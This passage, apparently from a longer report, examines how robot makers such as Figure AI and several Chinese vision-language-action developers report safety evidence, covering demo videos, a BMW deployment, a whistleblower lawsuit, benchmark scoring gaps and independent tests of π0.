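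In four shorter videos, the robot uses its fingers to unscrew a bottle cap, take a pill out of an organiser, push 5 millilitres from a syringe and pick metal parts out of a box. The pill and syringe tasks are similar to ones in which a small error could seriously harm someone. Figure describes the syringe task as dispensing "exactly 5 ml", but doesn't report the measured volumes or how much they varied between attempts.

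The robot used for these tasks, Figure 03, has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of 3 grams, about the weight of a few paperclips. They should help it hold a pill without crushing it. Because the sensors are in the fingertips, they won't detect the robot's elbow hitting someone. They also can't determine whether a person should be taking the pill.

### What a demonstration can show

A demonstration can show that a behaviour is possible. The dishwasher video shows that a humanoid can walk across a kitchen carrying dishes, which many people would reasonably have doubted a few years ago. This may be the most important fact for someone deciding whether to fund research. Someone deciding whether to let the robot into their kitchen also needs to know how often it fails, and they cannot learn that from a video without a record of the other runs.

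Companies could easily supply this record. In an interview about an earlier video, a Figure engineer told IEEE Spectrum that the team did two or three practice runs that morning and then filmed three takes. All three succeeded, and the team filmed the extra takes to get the cleanest version.

This answer makes the video more believable, but it is still weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds in three out of three takes could have a long-run failure rate as high as 63%. The engineer also said the laboratory had been running the task regularly for some time. The results of those runs would be far more informative than the three takes, since nobody was choosing among them for a video.

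The same interview explains how Figure compared the robot's speed with a human's. The company timed its founder, Brett Adcock, and a few engineers doing the task and used the average as a rough baseline. A rough baseline is fine, but viewers who see only a precise-looking percentage on the screen might assume a more careful study.

A video also may not show whether a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt, and then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The video was good evidence that Optimus's hands could handle cloth, but without Musk's clarification, many viewers would also have taken it as evidence of what the robot's model could do.

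Tesla's event in October 2024 raised the same problem in front of a live audience. Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks, partly under remote human control. A crowded party is a useful setting for assessing a humanoid's safety, since guests lean in, reach out and walk behind it without warning. But if a robot stopped its hand short of a guest's face, an observer could not tell whether the model or a remote operator had stopped it. A party without injuries is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe near people.

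"Partly teleoperated" can also mean several things. A network may keep the robot upright while a person moves its arms, or the robot may act alone until it gets stuck and a person takes over. Or the person may only choose the next task. The model's responsibility for safety differs greatly between these arrangements. Companies could state which one applied in a one-line caption with each video. Figure's statement that its Helix 02 videos are "fully autonomous, not teleoperated" is a good example, though it would be better if it also mentioned whether someone stood by with an emergency stop.

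Tesla is a listed company, so investors also learn about Optimus from its filings and earnings calls. Tesla can face legal consequences if these mislead shareholders, which is a reason to take them more seriously than a promotional event. But their main purpose is to help people value the company. Tesla could meet a production target, for example, even if its robots fell over every day.

### Eleven months at a BMW plant

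A long deployment can provide some of the evidence that a video lacks, because the robot also has to work on days when nobody is filming. At BMW's plant, Figure AI's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where industrial robots welded them. It had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres in two seconds. Figure AI reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The company set three targets for it.

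| Measure | Target | Result in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 seconds of loading | None |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | More than 99% per shift | None |
| Interventions (a person pauses or resets the robot) | None per shift | None |

These measures are sensible and clearly defined, so it is more frustrating that the results are missing. Figure instead reports totals: the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is about 30,000 cycles. The robot could have misplaced parts in nearly 300 of those cycles and still have met a 99% target overall.

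The totals also allow a rough check on speed. Spread over 1,250 hours, 30,000 cycles come to one every

$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}}{30{,}000} = 150\ \text{s},$$

compared with the target of 84 seconds. This doesn't mean that the robot was slow. The running time may include early tests, waiting for the production line or breaks between batches. But it may also include time when the robot was stuck and waiting for someone to reset it, and the post gives no way to tell these apart.

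Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped it design the next robot, so it presumably has the count. The running time equals about 125 ten-hour shifts. Even an average of one intervention per shift, or about 125 in all, would be a respectable result for a first deployment, and knowing the count would give other factories a realistic idea of how much attention such a robot needs.

The total number of interventions would not be enough for a safety assessment, because Figure counts both pauses and resets as interventions. The log would also need to give the reason for each one, to distinguish interventions caused by a slipped part from those caused by a person stepping into the robot's path.

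Figure also estimates that the robot took more than 1.2 million steps, but the post doesn't mention falls. If the robot never fell, the 95% upper bound on its rate of falling would be about one fall per 400,000 steps, which would be an impressive safety result. If it fell 20 times, a factory manager would want to know how close people were to it each time.

Figure's account of hardware failures is more open. It describes them as minimal and says the forearm failed most often, because it packs three directions of movement and a lot of electronics into a small, warm space. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Few companies volunteer such useful engineering lessons about their own products, but this one is about keeping the robot running. Figure doesn't report whether failed wrists simply stopped or did something that could injure a person,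 such as dropping a sheet of metal.

BMW Group had described an earlier trial of Figure 02 at the plant as a successful test in real production. BMW's approval is some evidence of safety, since it has its own workers to protect. But the post on the longer deployment doesn't say whether workers could enter the robot's area while it was moving, or what would have stopped the robot if they had. The post also doesn't mention Helix, so the results may not be evidence about that model.

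### The safety centre and Figure 03

Contrary Research lists safety among five areas in which Figure is developing its robots. In January 2025, Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety, which Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* describes as an in-house division devoted entirely to safety. Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer who had worked at Amazon Robotics, led it. Culverhouse's *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029* (2025) reported that the company announced plans that same month to ship 100,000 robots within four years.

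The centre's programme addressed many of the gaps in Figure's posts. According to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, the centre's engineers planned to test whether the robots stay stable when standing and moving, recognise people and animals, and can move out of the way to avoid injuring someone. Gruendel also wanted certification to depend on where a robot works. A sensor that detects people reliably in an office may fail in a dusty factory, so a test for office equipment would not be enough there.

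Most importantly, Figure promised quarterly reports on its progress, including a list of failures. That list would go further than anything in Physical Intelligence's papers or NVIDIA's cards. The centre would have had time for three reports before the BMW post, which was an obvious place to link to them. Neither that post nor the one on Helix 02 mentions the centre or its reports.

Gruendel published an update on LinkedIn in June 2025. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* quotes him as saying that, after "iterative testing to extremes", Figure believes its battery is the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market. This work is worthwhile because battery fires are a serious hazard in a home. But the quoted passage gives no test results, and battery testing doesn't show whether the robot's arms are safe.

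Figure introduced Figure 03 in October 2025. *Figure AI*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the robot's physical safety features as soft materials, foam of several densities, and a UN 38.3-certified battery with multiple layers of protection. Lyons-Cunha's *Figure AI* describes the robot as aimed at home use, with "improved safety".

Foam is a sensible choice because it softens collisions, but a buyer would need to know the contact force with and without it, measured at the robot's top speed. Foam also does little to protect someone pinned between the robot and a wall, because the arm keeps pushing after the foam has compressed.

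UN 38.3 is a set of transport tests for lithium batteries, including vibration, shock, temperature changes and short circuits. Passing is good evidence that a battery is safe to transport, but weaker evidence that it will stay safe through years of charging indoors. The tests don't measure how the robot behaves near people.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

Gruendel left Figure on 2 September 2025, about seven months after the company announced the centre. On 21 November he sued Figure in a federal court in Northern California, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported. Figure denied this, and a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court.

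In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports Gruendel's allegations about impact tests on Figure 02, the model that worked at BMW. Gruendel claims that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. He estimated that it could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

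Other allegations concern how Figure managed these risks. Mike Kalil reports Gruendel's claims that staff stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that one robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped work on certifying its emergency stop, and that an engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds that Figure allegedly had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If so, the centre would have struggled to publish a complete list of failures.

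Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* that Gruendel prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and that he claims the company "gutted" the plan in the same month that a large funding round closed. According to Mike Kalil, Gruendel also alleges that managers rejected some precautions because they would make the robots look less impressive to investors. This incentive is plausible, whether or not Figure acted on it, because a barrier or a person holding a stop button makes a video less exciting.

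These are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal, and the person making them is seeking damages. They are also unusually specific, and the court should be able to check many of them against the impact-test measurements and the dented refrigerator. Many industrial robots can kill a person, and factories manage this risk by keeping people out of reach. If the measurements are right, the robot's force is a much more serious problem when people work within its reach and nothing reliably limits its speed, as the complaint alleges.

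The court may never need to decide how dangerous Figure's robots were, because two of the California laws in the case focus on why Figure fired Gruendel. DDG explains that one protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The other presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise. Either side could therefore win regardless of how safe the robots are.

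Gruendel and Figure give different reasons for his dismissal. Gruendel says Figure told him of a change in business direction, weeks after he received a raise and a favourable performance review. Figure has publicly said it dismissed him for poor performance. The review would help Gruendel's case on this point if he can produce it. He has asked for a jury trial, but Figure had not filed a response when Mike Kalil wrote about the suit, so these reports cover only its opening stage.

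### Secrecy and safety facts

Companies usually withhold details about their robots for commercial reasons. Humanoid makers compete for customers, engineers and investors, and a rival could save months of work by learning how another company trained its model or built its robot's hands. That is a fair reason not to publish training data, circuit diagrams or model weights.

Protecting information from competitors is a poor explanation for missing failure counts. Figure AI has published the size of both networks in Helix, how often they run, how much data it used and how the networks communicate. A rival could learn far more from these details than from how often the robot dropped an object. Figure's BMW post also describes the fault in the forearm's electronics, which is useful to a competitor, but omits how often the forearm failed, which would mostly be useful to customers.

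Companies could publish quite a lot about safety without revealing how they build their robots:

| Fact | What a buyer would learn |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts behind each video | Roughly how often the task fails |
| What a remote operator controlled, and for how long | Whether the model or a person avoided accidents |
| Interventions per 100 hours, with reasons | How often someone had to prevent harm |
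| Falls per 100 hours, and the load carried | How far away people should stand |
| Top speed and contact force of the arm | How badly a collision could hurt |
| Stopping distance, and whether the robot stays upright | Whether the emergency stop protects people nearby |
| Share of harmful test instructions carried out | Whether the robot needs a separate check on commands |

Publishing some of these facts could hurt a company's business even though they reveal no designs. A company that reports 20 falls will look worse than one that reports nothing, and its rivals may use the figure to win sales. Customers may also object, since a carmaker might not want the public to know how often its production line stopped. These concerns are real but mostly about reputation. Companies could reduce the first problem by agreeing to report the same figures, and the second by leaving out the customer's name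 or combining data from several sites.

Secrecy about misuse is easier to justify. If a company finds that a phrase makes its robot ignore a safety check, it should fix the problem before publishing the phrase. It can still report how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded, as OpenAI does for its language models.

In January 2025, Figure promised to publish a list of failures every quarter, so it evidently did not regard them as a trade secret at the time.

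## Technical reports on Chinese vision-language-action models

Several Chinese developers publish long technical reports, usually released with the model, that include the trial counts and descriptions of failures missing from Figure's posts. The reports contain a lot about how often robots failed at their tasks, but much less about whether a robot hit, broke or endangered anything.

The sample consists of five English-language reports from 2026. Each accompanies a downloadable model and covers tests on real robots. Two describe models from the company Robbyant. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues) presents LingBot-VLA, and *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) presents LingBot-VLA 2.0. The other three are Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* and Lejoin Intelligence's *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*. The last describes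 a version of LingBot-VLA 2.0 retrained for factory work with Leju's Kuavo humanoid.

The sample excludes AgiBot's GO-1, Unitree's UnifoLM-VLA-0 and ByteDance's GR-3, so it can't show what every Chinese developer publishes. Warnings may also appear outside the reports, as with NVIDIA's disclaimer for N1.6, which appears only on linked pages. Lejoin Intelligence offers its files on OpenLET, ModelScope and Hugging Face, and a notice or licence on any of these platforms could contain a safety condition.

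### Tests on real robots

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 100 tabletop tasks on each of four robots | 22,500 in all, including rival models | 16.9% success, 35.2% task progress |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Taking Lego apart; folding towels | 30 Lego runs; two half-hour towel sessions | 1.2 towels a minute; Lego success rates in a chart |
| Wall-OSS-0.5, before fine-tuning | 17 | 10 per task | 51.1% task progress |
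| Wall-OSS-0.5, after fine-tuning | 15 | 10 per task | 60.5% task progress |
| Kuavo-VLA | 25 | 15 per task | 48.3% success, 74.5% task progress |

These numbers are lower than the 90% and more that Physical Intelligence often reports for familiar tasks, but the tasks are different. About half of the basic actions in the LingBot-VLA tests were not among the 100 most common actions in its training data. π0.5, which all four developers used as a baseline, averaged 27.3% task progress in Robbyant's tests, 32.1% in Lejoin Intelligence's and 43.0% in X Square Robot's. Because the same model's results differ this much between tests, it is unwise to rank models across reports.

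LingBot-VLA's results also show how much simulation can overstate a model's performance. The model succeeded in 88.6% of trials in tidy simulated scenes, but in only about one in six on real robots. Although the choice of tasks explains part of this gap, it is still a good reason to check any simulated safety result on a physical robot.

If Wu and colleagues divided their 22,500 trials evenly among the models, about 20,000 trials failed. Records of those failures would be very useful to a safety researcher, because even if only 1% involved a collision, there would be 200 to study.

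### A rule for stopping after a collision

Lejoin Intelligence states a safety rule in the main text, where it describes its benchmark. Each run ends after three minutes, after three failed subtasks in a row, or "upon a safety-critical event such as a collision". To apply the last condition, the testers must have watched for collisions.

But Lejoin Intelligence doesn't report how many runs ended in a collision. Kuavo-VLA failed 194 of its 375 runs, and any number of those could have involved one. The company ran three other models through the same tests, and 1,185 of the 1,500 runs across all four failed, which should be enough to compare how often the models hit things. The report would also need to define a collision, since the tasks include pushing boxes along a conveyor belt and flattening packaging with a hammer.

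Lejoin Intelligence also tries to keep collisions out of the training data. Reviewers send a demonstration back if the arm knocks into the workpiece, the fixture or itself, because "a demonstration containing a collision teaches the collision". For LingBot-VLA, Wu and colleagues similarly told teleoperators to keep the gripper clear of work surfaces and to slow down when touching objects.

These steps probably improve physical safety, although both teams present them as ways to get good training data. But they also give the model fewer examples of how to recover from a collision than π0 had, because π0 was trained partly on clumsy runs.

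### Candour about failure

*KUAVO-VLA-1.0* is unusually explicit about how much its evidence can support. It states that with 15 runs per task, the 95% interval around a single success rate spans about 20 to 45 percentage points. The report therefore draws conclusions from the whole set of tasks and warns readers not to trust the difference on any single task.

They apply the same caution to a result in their favour. Five of the 25 tasks were absent from the retraining data, and on those Kuavo-VLA succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 25.3% for LingBot-VLA 2.0. In the abstract, they call this sample "too small to settle that second margin". The per-task results show why:

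| | Kuavo-VLA | LingBot-VLA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 32 of 75 runs | 19 of 75 runs |
| Without snack sorting | 21 of 60 runs | 19 of 60 runs |

Nearly the whole lead comes from sorting snacks. Kuavo-VLA won on two tasks, lost on two and tied on one.

Lejoin Intelligence also discloses that Kuavo-VLA was trained on the data for the other 20 tasks in both stages of training, while the rival models were trained on those data only once. It evaluated the last saved version of every model, so its scores avoid the upward bias that comes from picking the best of several versions, which NVIDIA did in simulation. It also says that its photographs of the robot at work show only successful runs, a label Figure could easily add to its videos.

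The descriptions of failures are just as specific. When the robot scans a QR code, the scene looks the same before and after, so it may keep scanning. When it had to squeeze a toy chicken four times, it lost track of its progress and never completed the task. It can bring a column to the mouth of a ring but not insert it. When it passes an object from one arm to the other, it may let go too early, or the two arms may work against each other.

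These details about failures help a factory manager judge whether the robot can do the job. They don't include information about harm, such as what the robot hit, what it dropped and who was within reach. Some of the failures could clearly be dangerous. With the hammer, for example, the robot may keep pressing after the flap is flat, which could injure someone reaching in to take the box. The report treats this as a problem of recognising when the task is complete.

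The steel-bar task shows that even a detailed score can reveal little about harm. The robot has to pull three bars from a stack, and it earns one point for pulling out each bar and another for placing it stably on the table. Over 15 runs, it earned 50 of 90 points. It could have pulled out 25 bars and placed them all, or pulled out all 45 and placed only five, with the other 40 still in the gripper when the run ended or dropped somewhere else. Under this scoring, a bar that falls on someone's foot loses no more points than a bar left in the stack, which loses two.

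X Square Robot's scoring has the same gap. In the water task, the robot earns points for moving the cup, lifting the kettle, pouring, setting the kettle down and withdrawing its arm, but loses none for spilling water or dropping the kettle. Wall-OSS-0.5 scored 25 out of 100 on this task after fine-tuning, so something went wrong in most runs, but readers can't tell from the score whether the robot spilled water or dropped the kettle. X Square Robot defines a success rate in its appendix but reports only task progress for its real-robot tests, so readers also can't tell how many runs the robot completed.

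### Testing a model before fine-tuning

X Square Robot tested Wall-OSS-0.5 on 17 tasks before fine-tuning it for any of them. Twelve were represented in the model's training data and five were new in that form. NVIDIA can argue that safety tests of a base model have limited value because customers will change it, but X Square Robot's tests show that a developer can still learn a lot from testing the model it releases.

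The model sorted coloured blocks perfectly and scored 96% at putting the requested fruit on a tray. It scored 82% on one of the new tasks, pulling a slack rope taut with both hands, but only 10% at folding towels and 9% at plugging in a charger.

X Square Robot wanted to know whether general training produces useful behaviour by itself. The same setup would suit a refusal test, because the model already follows some simple instructions reliably. A tester could give the model the same harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and measure how much its behaviour changed.

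The results also show why such a test has to use the version that the developer releases. X Square Robot tested six versions of the model saved during training. The block-sorting score was 87.5% after 200,000 training steps, fell to 51.5% at 300,000 and rose to 96% at 350,000. Some of this variation is chance, because each score comes from ten runs, but it would be risky to assume that a safety result carries over from one version to the next.

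Testing on recorded data, which requires no robot trials, may not be good enough either. Lejoin Intelligence repeatedly found that the version of its model with the smallest prediction error on recordings did not perform best on the robot. If this error can't reliably identify the most capable version, there is little reason to expect it to identify the safest one.

### Smooth motion and real-time execution

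A large model takes time to compute its next commands. The simplest solution is synchronous execution, in which the robot finishes its current commands and then pauses each time the model computes new ones. In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps following its old commands while the model computes new ones. But the old and new commands may not fit together, and the arm may jerk when it switches between them.

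Xiaomi Robotics built much of its method around this problem. Its model needs 80 milliseconds to compute one second of movement, which consists of 30 commands. During that time, the robot carries out about

$$0.08\ \text{s} \times 30\ \text{commands/s} = 2.4$$

commands from the old plan. Xiaomi Robotics gives these commands to the model as the start of the new plan so that the two join smoothly.

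This can teach the model to copy the old commands and pay less attention to the camera, because successive commands are usually similar. In one version, the robot sometimes picked up several layers of towel at once and then flung the towel repeatedly without changing its grip. To prevent this, Xiaomi Robotics blocks the later commands in each new plan from using the old ones, so the model has to base those later commands on the images and the instruction.

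The improved version folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about one a minute for π0.5 and for Xiaomi's own synchronous version. It was also the fastest with the Lego bricks, but the two synchronous models had slightly higher success rates. Xiaomi Robotics explains that asynchronous models react more slowly and grip less precisely. Tension then builds between the brick and the gripper, which "can cause bricks to eject away from the workspace".

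Xiaomi Robotics makes this remark in the main text to explain lost points. It is one of the few descriptions of a physical hazard in these reports. A flying Lego brick is unlikely to hurt anybody unless it hits an eye, but a metal part under similar tension could do real damage. Xiaomi Robotics does not report how many bricks flew off or how far they went.

Smoother motion has some safety benefits. A robot that doesn't jerk is less likely to spill a drink or lose its grip, and people nearby can predict its path more easily. But engineers measure smoothness by how abruptly the acceleration changes, a quantity called jerk. For positions $x$ recorded at intervals of $\Delta t$, it is approximately

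$$j_t = \frac{x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t}{(\Delta t)^3}.$$

Buyers cannot judge how hard a robot arm would hit someone by how smoothly it moves or how many towels it folds. An arm moving in a straight line at a constant 1 metre per second, for example, has zero jerk until contact.

Kuavo-VLA illustrates the difference between update rate and reaction time. The model computes 50 commands at a time, which last five seconds at 10 commands a second. Its controller fills in the gaps between commands and sends the robot 100 updates a second, which helps keep the motion smooth. But if a person reaches in at a random moment, it takes 2.5 seconds on average before the model begins to compute a plan that accounts for the hand. Lejoin Intelligence acknowledges that this limits how quickly the robot can react to a disturbance.

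The robot still succeeded in 80% of its runs at sorting switches from a moving conveyor belt, presumably because the model can plan ahead when an object moves predictably. A person's hand moves much less predictably than a conveyor belt. The report's deployment section describes how the robot and the computer exchange images and commands over a network, but it doesn't describe a protective stop or what the robot does if the connection fails.

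X Square Robot's model can compute a new plan 15 times a second with high-resolution images, or about 21 times with smaller ones. This speed could help a robot avoid people if the model responds correctly to them. X Square Robot pursued speed because delays make the robot worse at following moving objects and completing tasks. A safety test would put a dummy hand in the arm's path at random moments and measure how long the arm takes to stop and how hard it hits. The reports by X Square Robot, Xiaomi Robotics and Lejoin Intelligence include no such test.

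### Data filters that would remove a refusal

Developers clean their training data to get quick, fluent robots. Some of the same cleaning would remove examples of a robot behaving safely.

Wu and colleagues discard a robot recording for LingBot-VLA 2.0 if the robot barely moves for more than 95% of it. X Square Robot removes nearly motionless frames because they teach the model to pause for no reason. Both filters make sense for ordinary tasks. But if a developer recorded a robot staying still after being told to put a power bank on a cooktop, the LingBot filter would discard the recording, and X Square Robot's filter would remove most of its frames. X Square Robot's filter would also remove most frames in which a robot waits for a person to move their hands.

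Wu and colleagues also discard recordings with too much jerk. This removes sensor errors and clumsy teleoperation, but it could also remove emergency braking, such as when a teleoperator stops the arm just short of somebody's fingers. If an arm goes from steady motion to braking at 5 metres per second squared within one frame, at 30 frames per second, its jerk is 150 metres per second cubed. A smooth half-metre reach over two seconds peaks at about 4 metres per second cubed.

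LingBot-VLA 2.0 also learns from about 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people working with their hands. Wu and colleagues filter out clips in which another person's hands appear prominently, because the model might confuse them with the wearer's. This choice is technically reasonable, but it removes many of the scenes in which two people share a workspace and have to keep out of each other's way.

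Lejoin Intelligence does not filter demonstrations for stillness, but its reviewers check whether each one follows the intended procedure. They would presumably reject a demonstration of refusal unless the person recording it had defined refusing as the procedure.

These problems are fairly easy to fix. A developer could mark deliberate refusals, waits and emergency stops when recording them and exempt them from the filters. If a model doesn't learn to refuse, the pipeline may have deleted the examples, which is worth checking before concluding that the model can't learn to.

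### What the backbone still knows after robot training

To recognise bleach as dangerous, a robot needs the general knowledge of its backbone, and robot training can erase that knowledge. Xiaomi Robotics measured this loss. It trained one version of its model on robot data alone and another on a mixture of robot data and ordinary images with text, then gave both ten standard tests of reading, reasoning and image understanding.

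| Test | Original backbone | Trained on the mixture | Trained on robot data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general image questions) | 88.7 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is in the picture) | 89.7 | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 92.7 | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| ERQA (reasoning about physical scenes) | 40.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |

The version trained on robot data alone scored zero on all ten tests. Random guessing would score above zero on a multiple-choice test, so the model had probably lost the ability to produce usable answers. It may still have some of the knowledge, but questioning it would not reveal this. This result is stronger evidence than the general argument that a VLA may not inherit refusal from its backbone, because this model couldn't even answer questions about a picture.

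The mixture prevented most of the loss, which is encouraging for semantic safety. However, Xiaomi Robotics ran these tests before post-training. It then adapted the model to its own robot using only that robot's movement data, and in the synchronous version it let this training change the backbone. The collapse of the model trained on robot data alone suggests that this stage could erase some of the preserved knowledge. A safety assessor would want the same ten tests repeated on the post-trained model that folded the towels.

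X Square Robot also mixed in images and text, with less even results. Its model's score for finding the object it had to handle rose from 9.0% to 30.8% on the company's own test, but its score on general questions about real-world photographs fell from 59.2% to 44.2%. X Square Robot considers this a reasonable trade-off for a model whose main job is to move a robot. That may be right for sorting blocks, but a robot in a home needs broad knowledge to recognise hazards it has never handled. None of the tests in either report specifically covers hazards or harmful instructions.

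Preserving this knowledge would not be enough on its own, since the language models that Sun and colleagues tested refused far more often when responding in text than when controlling a gripper.

### Compared with American developers

The table compares the reports by Lejoin Intelligence, X Square Robot and Xiaomi Robotics with the research papers on π0.7 and GR00T N1. These two papers are the fairest American counterparts because they have the same form as the reports and a similar audience.

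| Item | The three Chinese reports | Papers on π0.7 and GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and limits | No hazards to people; Kuavo-VLA not reliable enough to run unattended | No hazards to people; weaker on unfamiliar tasks or objects |
| Training or design against harm | Kuavo-VLA: demonstrations with collisions rejected | π0.7: labels that steer the robot away from task mistakes |
| Refusal of harmful instructions | None | None |
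| Success rates | Trial counts in all three; only partial scores for Wall-OSS-0.5 on real robots | Trial counts for N1; none for π0.7's robot runs |
| Kinds and severity of failure | Five kinds described for Kuavo-VLA; ejected bricks for Xiaomi; no severity | Partial scores and a few descriptions; no severity |
| Tests near people or under misuse | None | None |
| Outside testing | None | None |
| Conditions for release | None | None |

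The Chinese developers in this comparison report at least as much as the American ones, and somewhat more on trial counts and kinds of failure, mostly because of Lejoin Intelligence. Reporting varies among the Chinese developers at least as much as it does between the two countries. The Xiaomi Robotics report has no limitations section and ends with plans for more data and better robustness. The X Square Robot report has one, but it covers the size of the backbone, the fixed set of movements, the hand-written scoring rules and the model's lack of memory.

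Wall-OSS-0.5 uses only images from a single moment, which also matters for safety. It can detect a hand near the gripper but may be unable to determine whether the hand is approaching or moving away.

NVIDIA's model cards are better than all three Chinese reports on limits of use, because they state that the models are not intended for applications that require functional safety. The nearest equivalent is Lejoin Intelligence's limitations section, which describes Kuavo-VLA as "well short of a policy a line can run unattended". The warning is clear and useful, but it is based on the success rate. A factory manager could reasonably conclude that someone should stand by to pick up dropped parts, without realizing that this person might also need to stay out of the arm's reach.

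The warning matters more because, according to Lejoin Intelligence, the model's practical value depends on whether "operators who did not train the model" can run its tasks. Those operators were not present when the testers stopped runs after collisions, so they have no other way to learn what the robot hit. The model can also send commands to two newer robots, the Kuavo 5 and Kuavo 5W, without changes to its command format. Lejoin Intelligence says it has no results for either robot, so the first people to run the model on them will be testing it themselves.

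## What outside tests and reviews of these models found

Outsiders have been running Physical Intelligence's models since the company released the code and weights of π0 in February 2025 (Physical Intelligence, 2025), so most of the outside evidence on real robots is about π0 and its variants. Some of it covers matters missing from the company's papers, including what happens when the arm meets a person's hand. But outsiders, like developers, have mostly measured whether the robot finishes its task, and have done most of their safety testing in simulation.

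### Three hundred trials in a university kitchen

*Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) describes more than 300 trials of π0-FAST-DROID by the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The model is a version of π0 that generates its movements as a series of codes. Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned it for DROID, a standard setup with one Franka arm, a wrist camera and a side camera. The researchers put the arm in a kitchen, improvised tasks, and tried to think of cases that would make the model fail.

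Average task progress was 42.3%. Results varied less between kinds of task than one might expect, except with the coffee machines, where the robot failed almost completely.

| Kind of task | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 38.4% | 24% |
| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% |
| Drawers, cabinets and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% |
| Folding fabric | 47.0% | 19.4% |
| Coffee machines | 8.0% | Not given |

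GRASP Lab calls this a "vibe-check" and warns against treating it as a rigorous benchmark. The averages depend on which tasks the researchers happened to choose, so they are a poor guide to how often the robot would fail in another kitchen. The researchers were also impressed, and point out that until recently nobody could download a controller, load it onto their own robot and expect it to do even simple things.

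Small changes in wording had large effects. The robot never managed to close a toy toilet when told to "close the toilet", but it always succeeded when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". When told to put a can into "the red tray", it succeeded in 58.3% of trials, but it never succeeded when the instruction was just "the tray". A refusal test therefore needs several wordings of each harmful instruction, because a robot that doesn't understand one wording may still act on another.

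### Hands, fingers and an arm that stops

GRASP Lab also tested the robot with people, which none of the developers' documents describes in any detail.

| Instruction | Task progress |
|---|---|
| Touch the index finger of an outstretched hand | 76.7% |
| Pick up the pineapple (a toy) and give it to the programmer | 62.5% |
| Give the whiteboard eraser to the programmer | 25% |
| Shake hands | 0% |

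The robot scored highest at touching a finger, but GRASP Lab adds that it used too much force, which doesn't lower the score. The researchers also report that the robot sometimes hit or gripped the user's hand by accident, which "could hurt the user". They attribute this to the model's poor sense of distance and its lack of safety constraints. They don't report how often it happened, but Physical Intelligence's papers give customers even less information.

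The same weakness caused collisions with objects. The robot hit the top of a coffee machine while trying to take out the cup underneath. When it had to put a bottle into a bowl, it didn't lift the bottle high enough and pushed the bowl instead, and telling it to raise the bottle higher did not help. A user who sees the arm heading for something fragile therefore can't count on a spoken warning to prevent a collision.

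People moving around in the background didn't distract the robot, which GRASP Lab counts as a strength. This helps the robot finish tasks, but it is less reassuring for safety. The researchers think the model relies mainly on its wrist camera. When they covered that camera, the robot froze in all four trials. When they covered the side camera partway through, it still succeeded in two of four. Four trials are very few, but if the researchers are right, the model relies least on the camera most likely to show somebody approaching from the side.

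The arm often stopped in the middle of a task. In one case it gripped a drawer handle and then did nothing. GRASP Lab attributes this to the training data, in which most images of a gripper on a handle come from moments when the robot was still, so the model stays still too. In other cases the model produced a garbled command, and the software kept the arm still until the next command arrived.

An arm that has stopped for either reason is still switched on and may start again without warning. GRASP Lab warns users not to shut down the model's server during such a pause, because the robot may move before the server restarts. Physical Intelligence suggested adding some randomness to the choice of movement so that the arm would eventually pull the drawer open. This may well help, but it also makes it harder to predict when the arm will move.

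### Blind comparisons at seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, avoids some of the weaknesses of improvised testing. It compared seven models on DROID robots at seven universities. For each comparison, a central server picks two models at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both models from the same starting position. They then score each model's progress from 0 to 100, say which run was better, and briefly explain why.

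The first round had 612 comparisons. To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The rankings from the blind comparisons matched the full results better than those from a conventional test, in which each model does 44 runs on a fixed set of 17 tasks. At about the same time, *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) called current evaluations of VLAs "insufficient", partly because the tests that include language instructions tend to cover few tasks.

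A standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is to give each model $i$ an ability score $\theta_i$ and assume that

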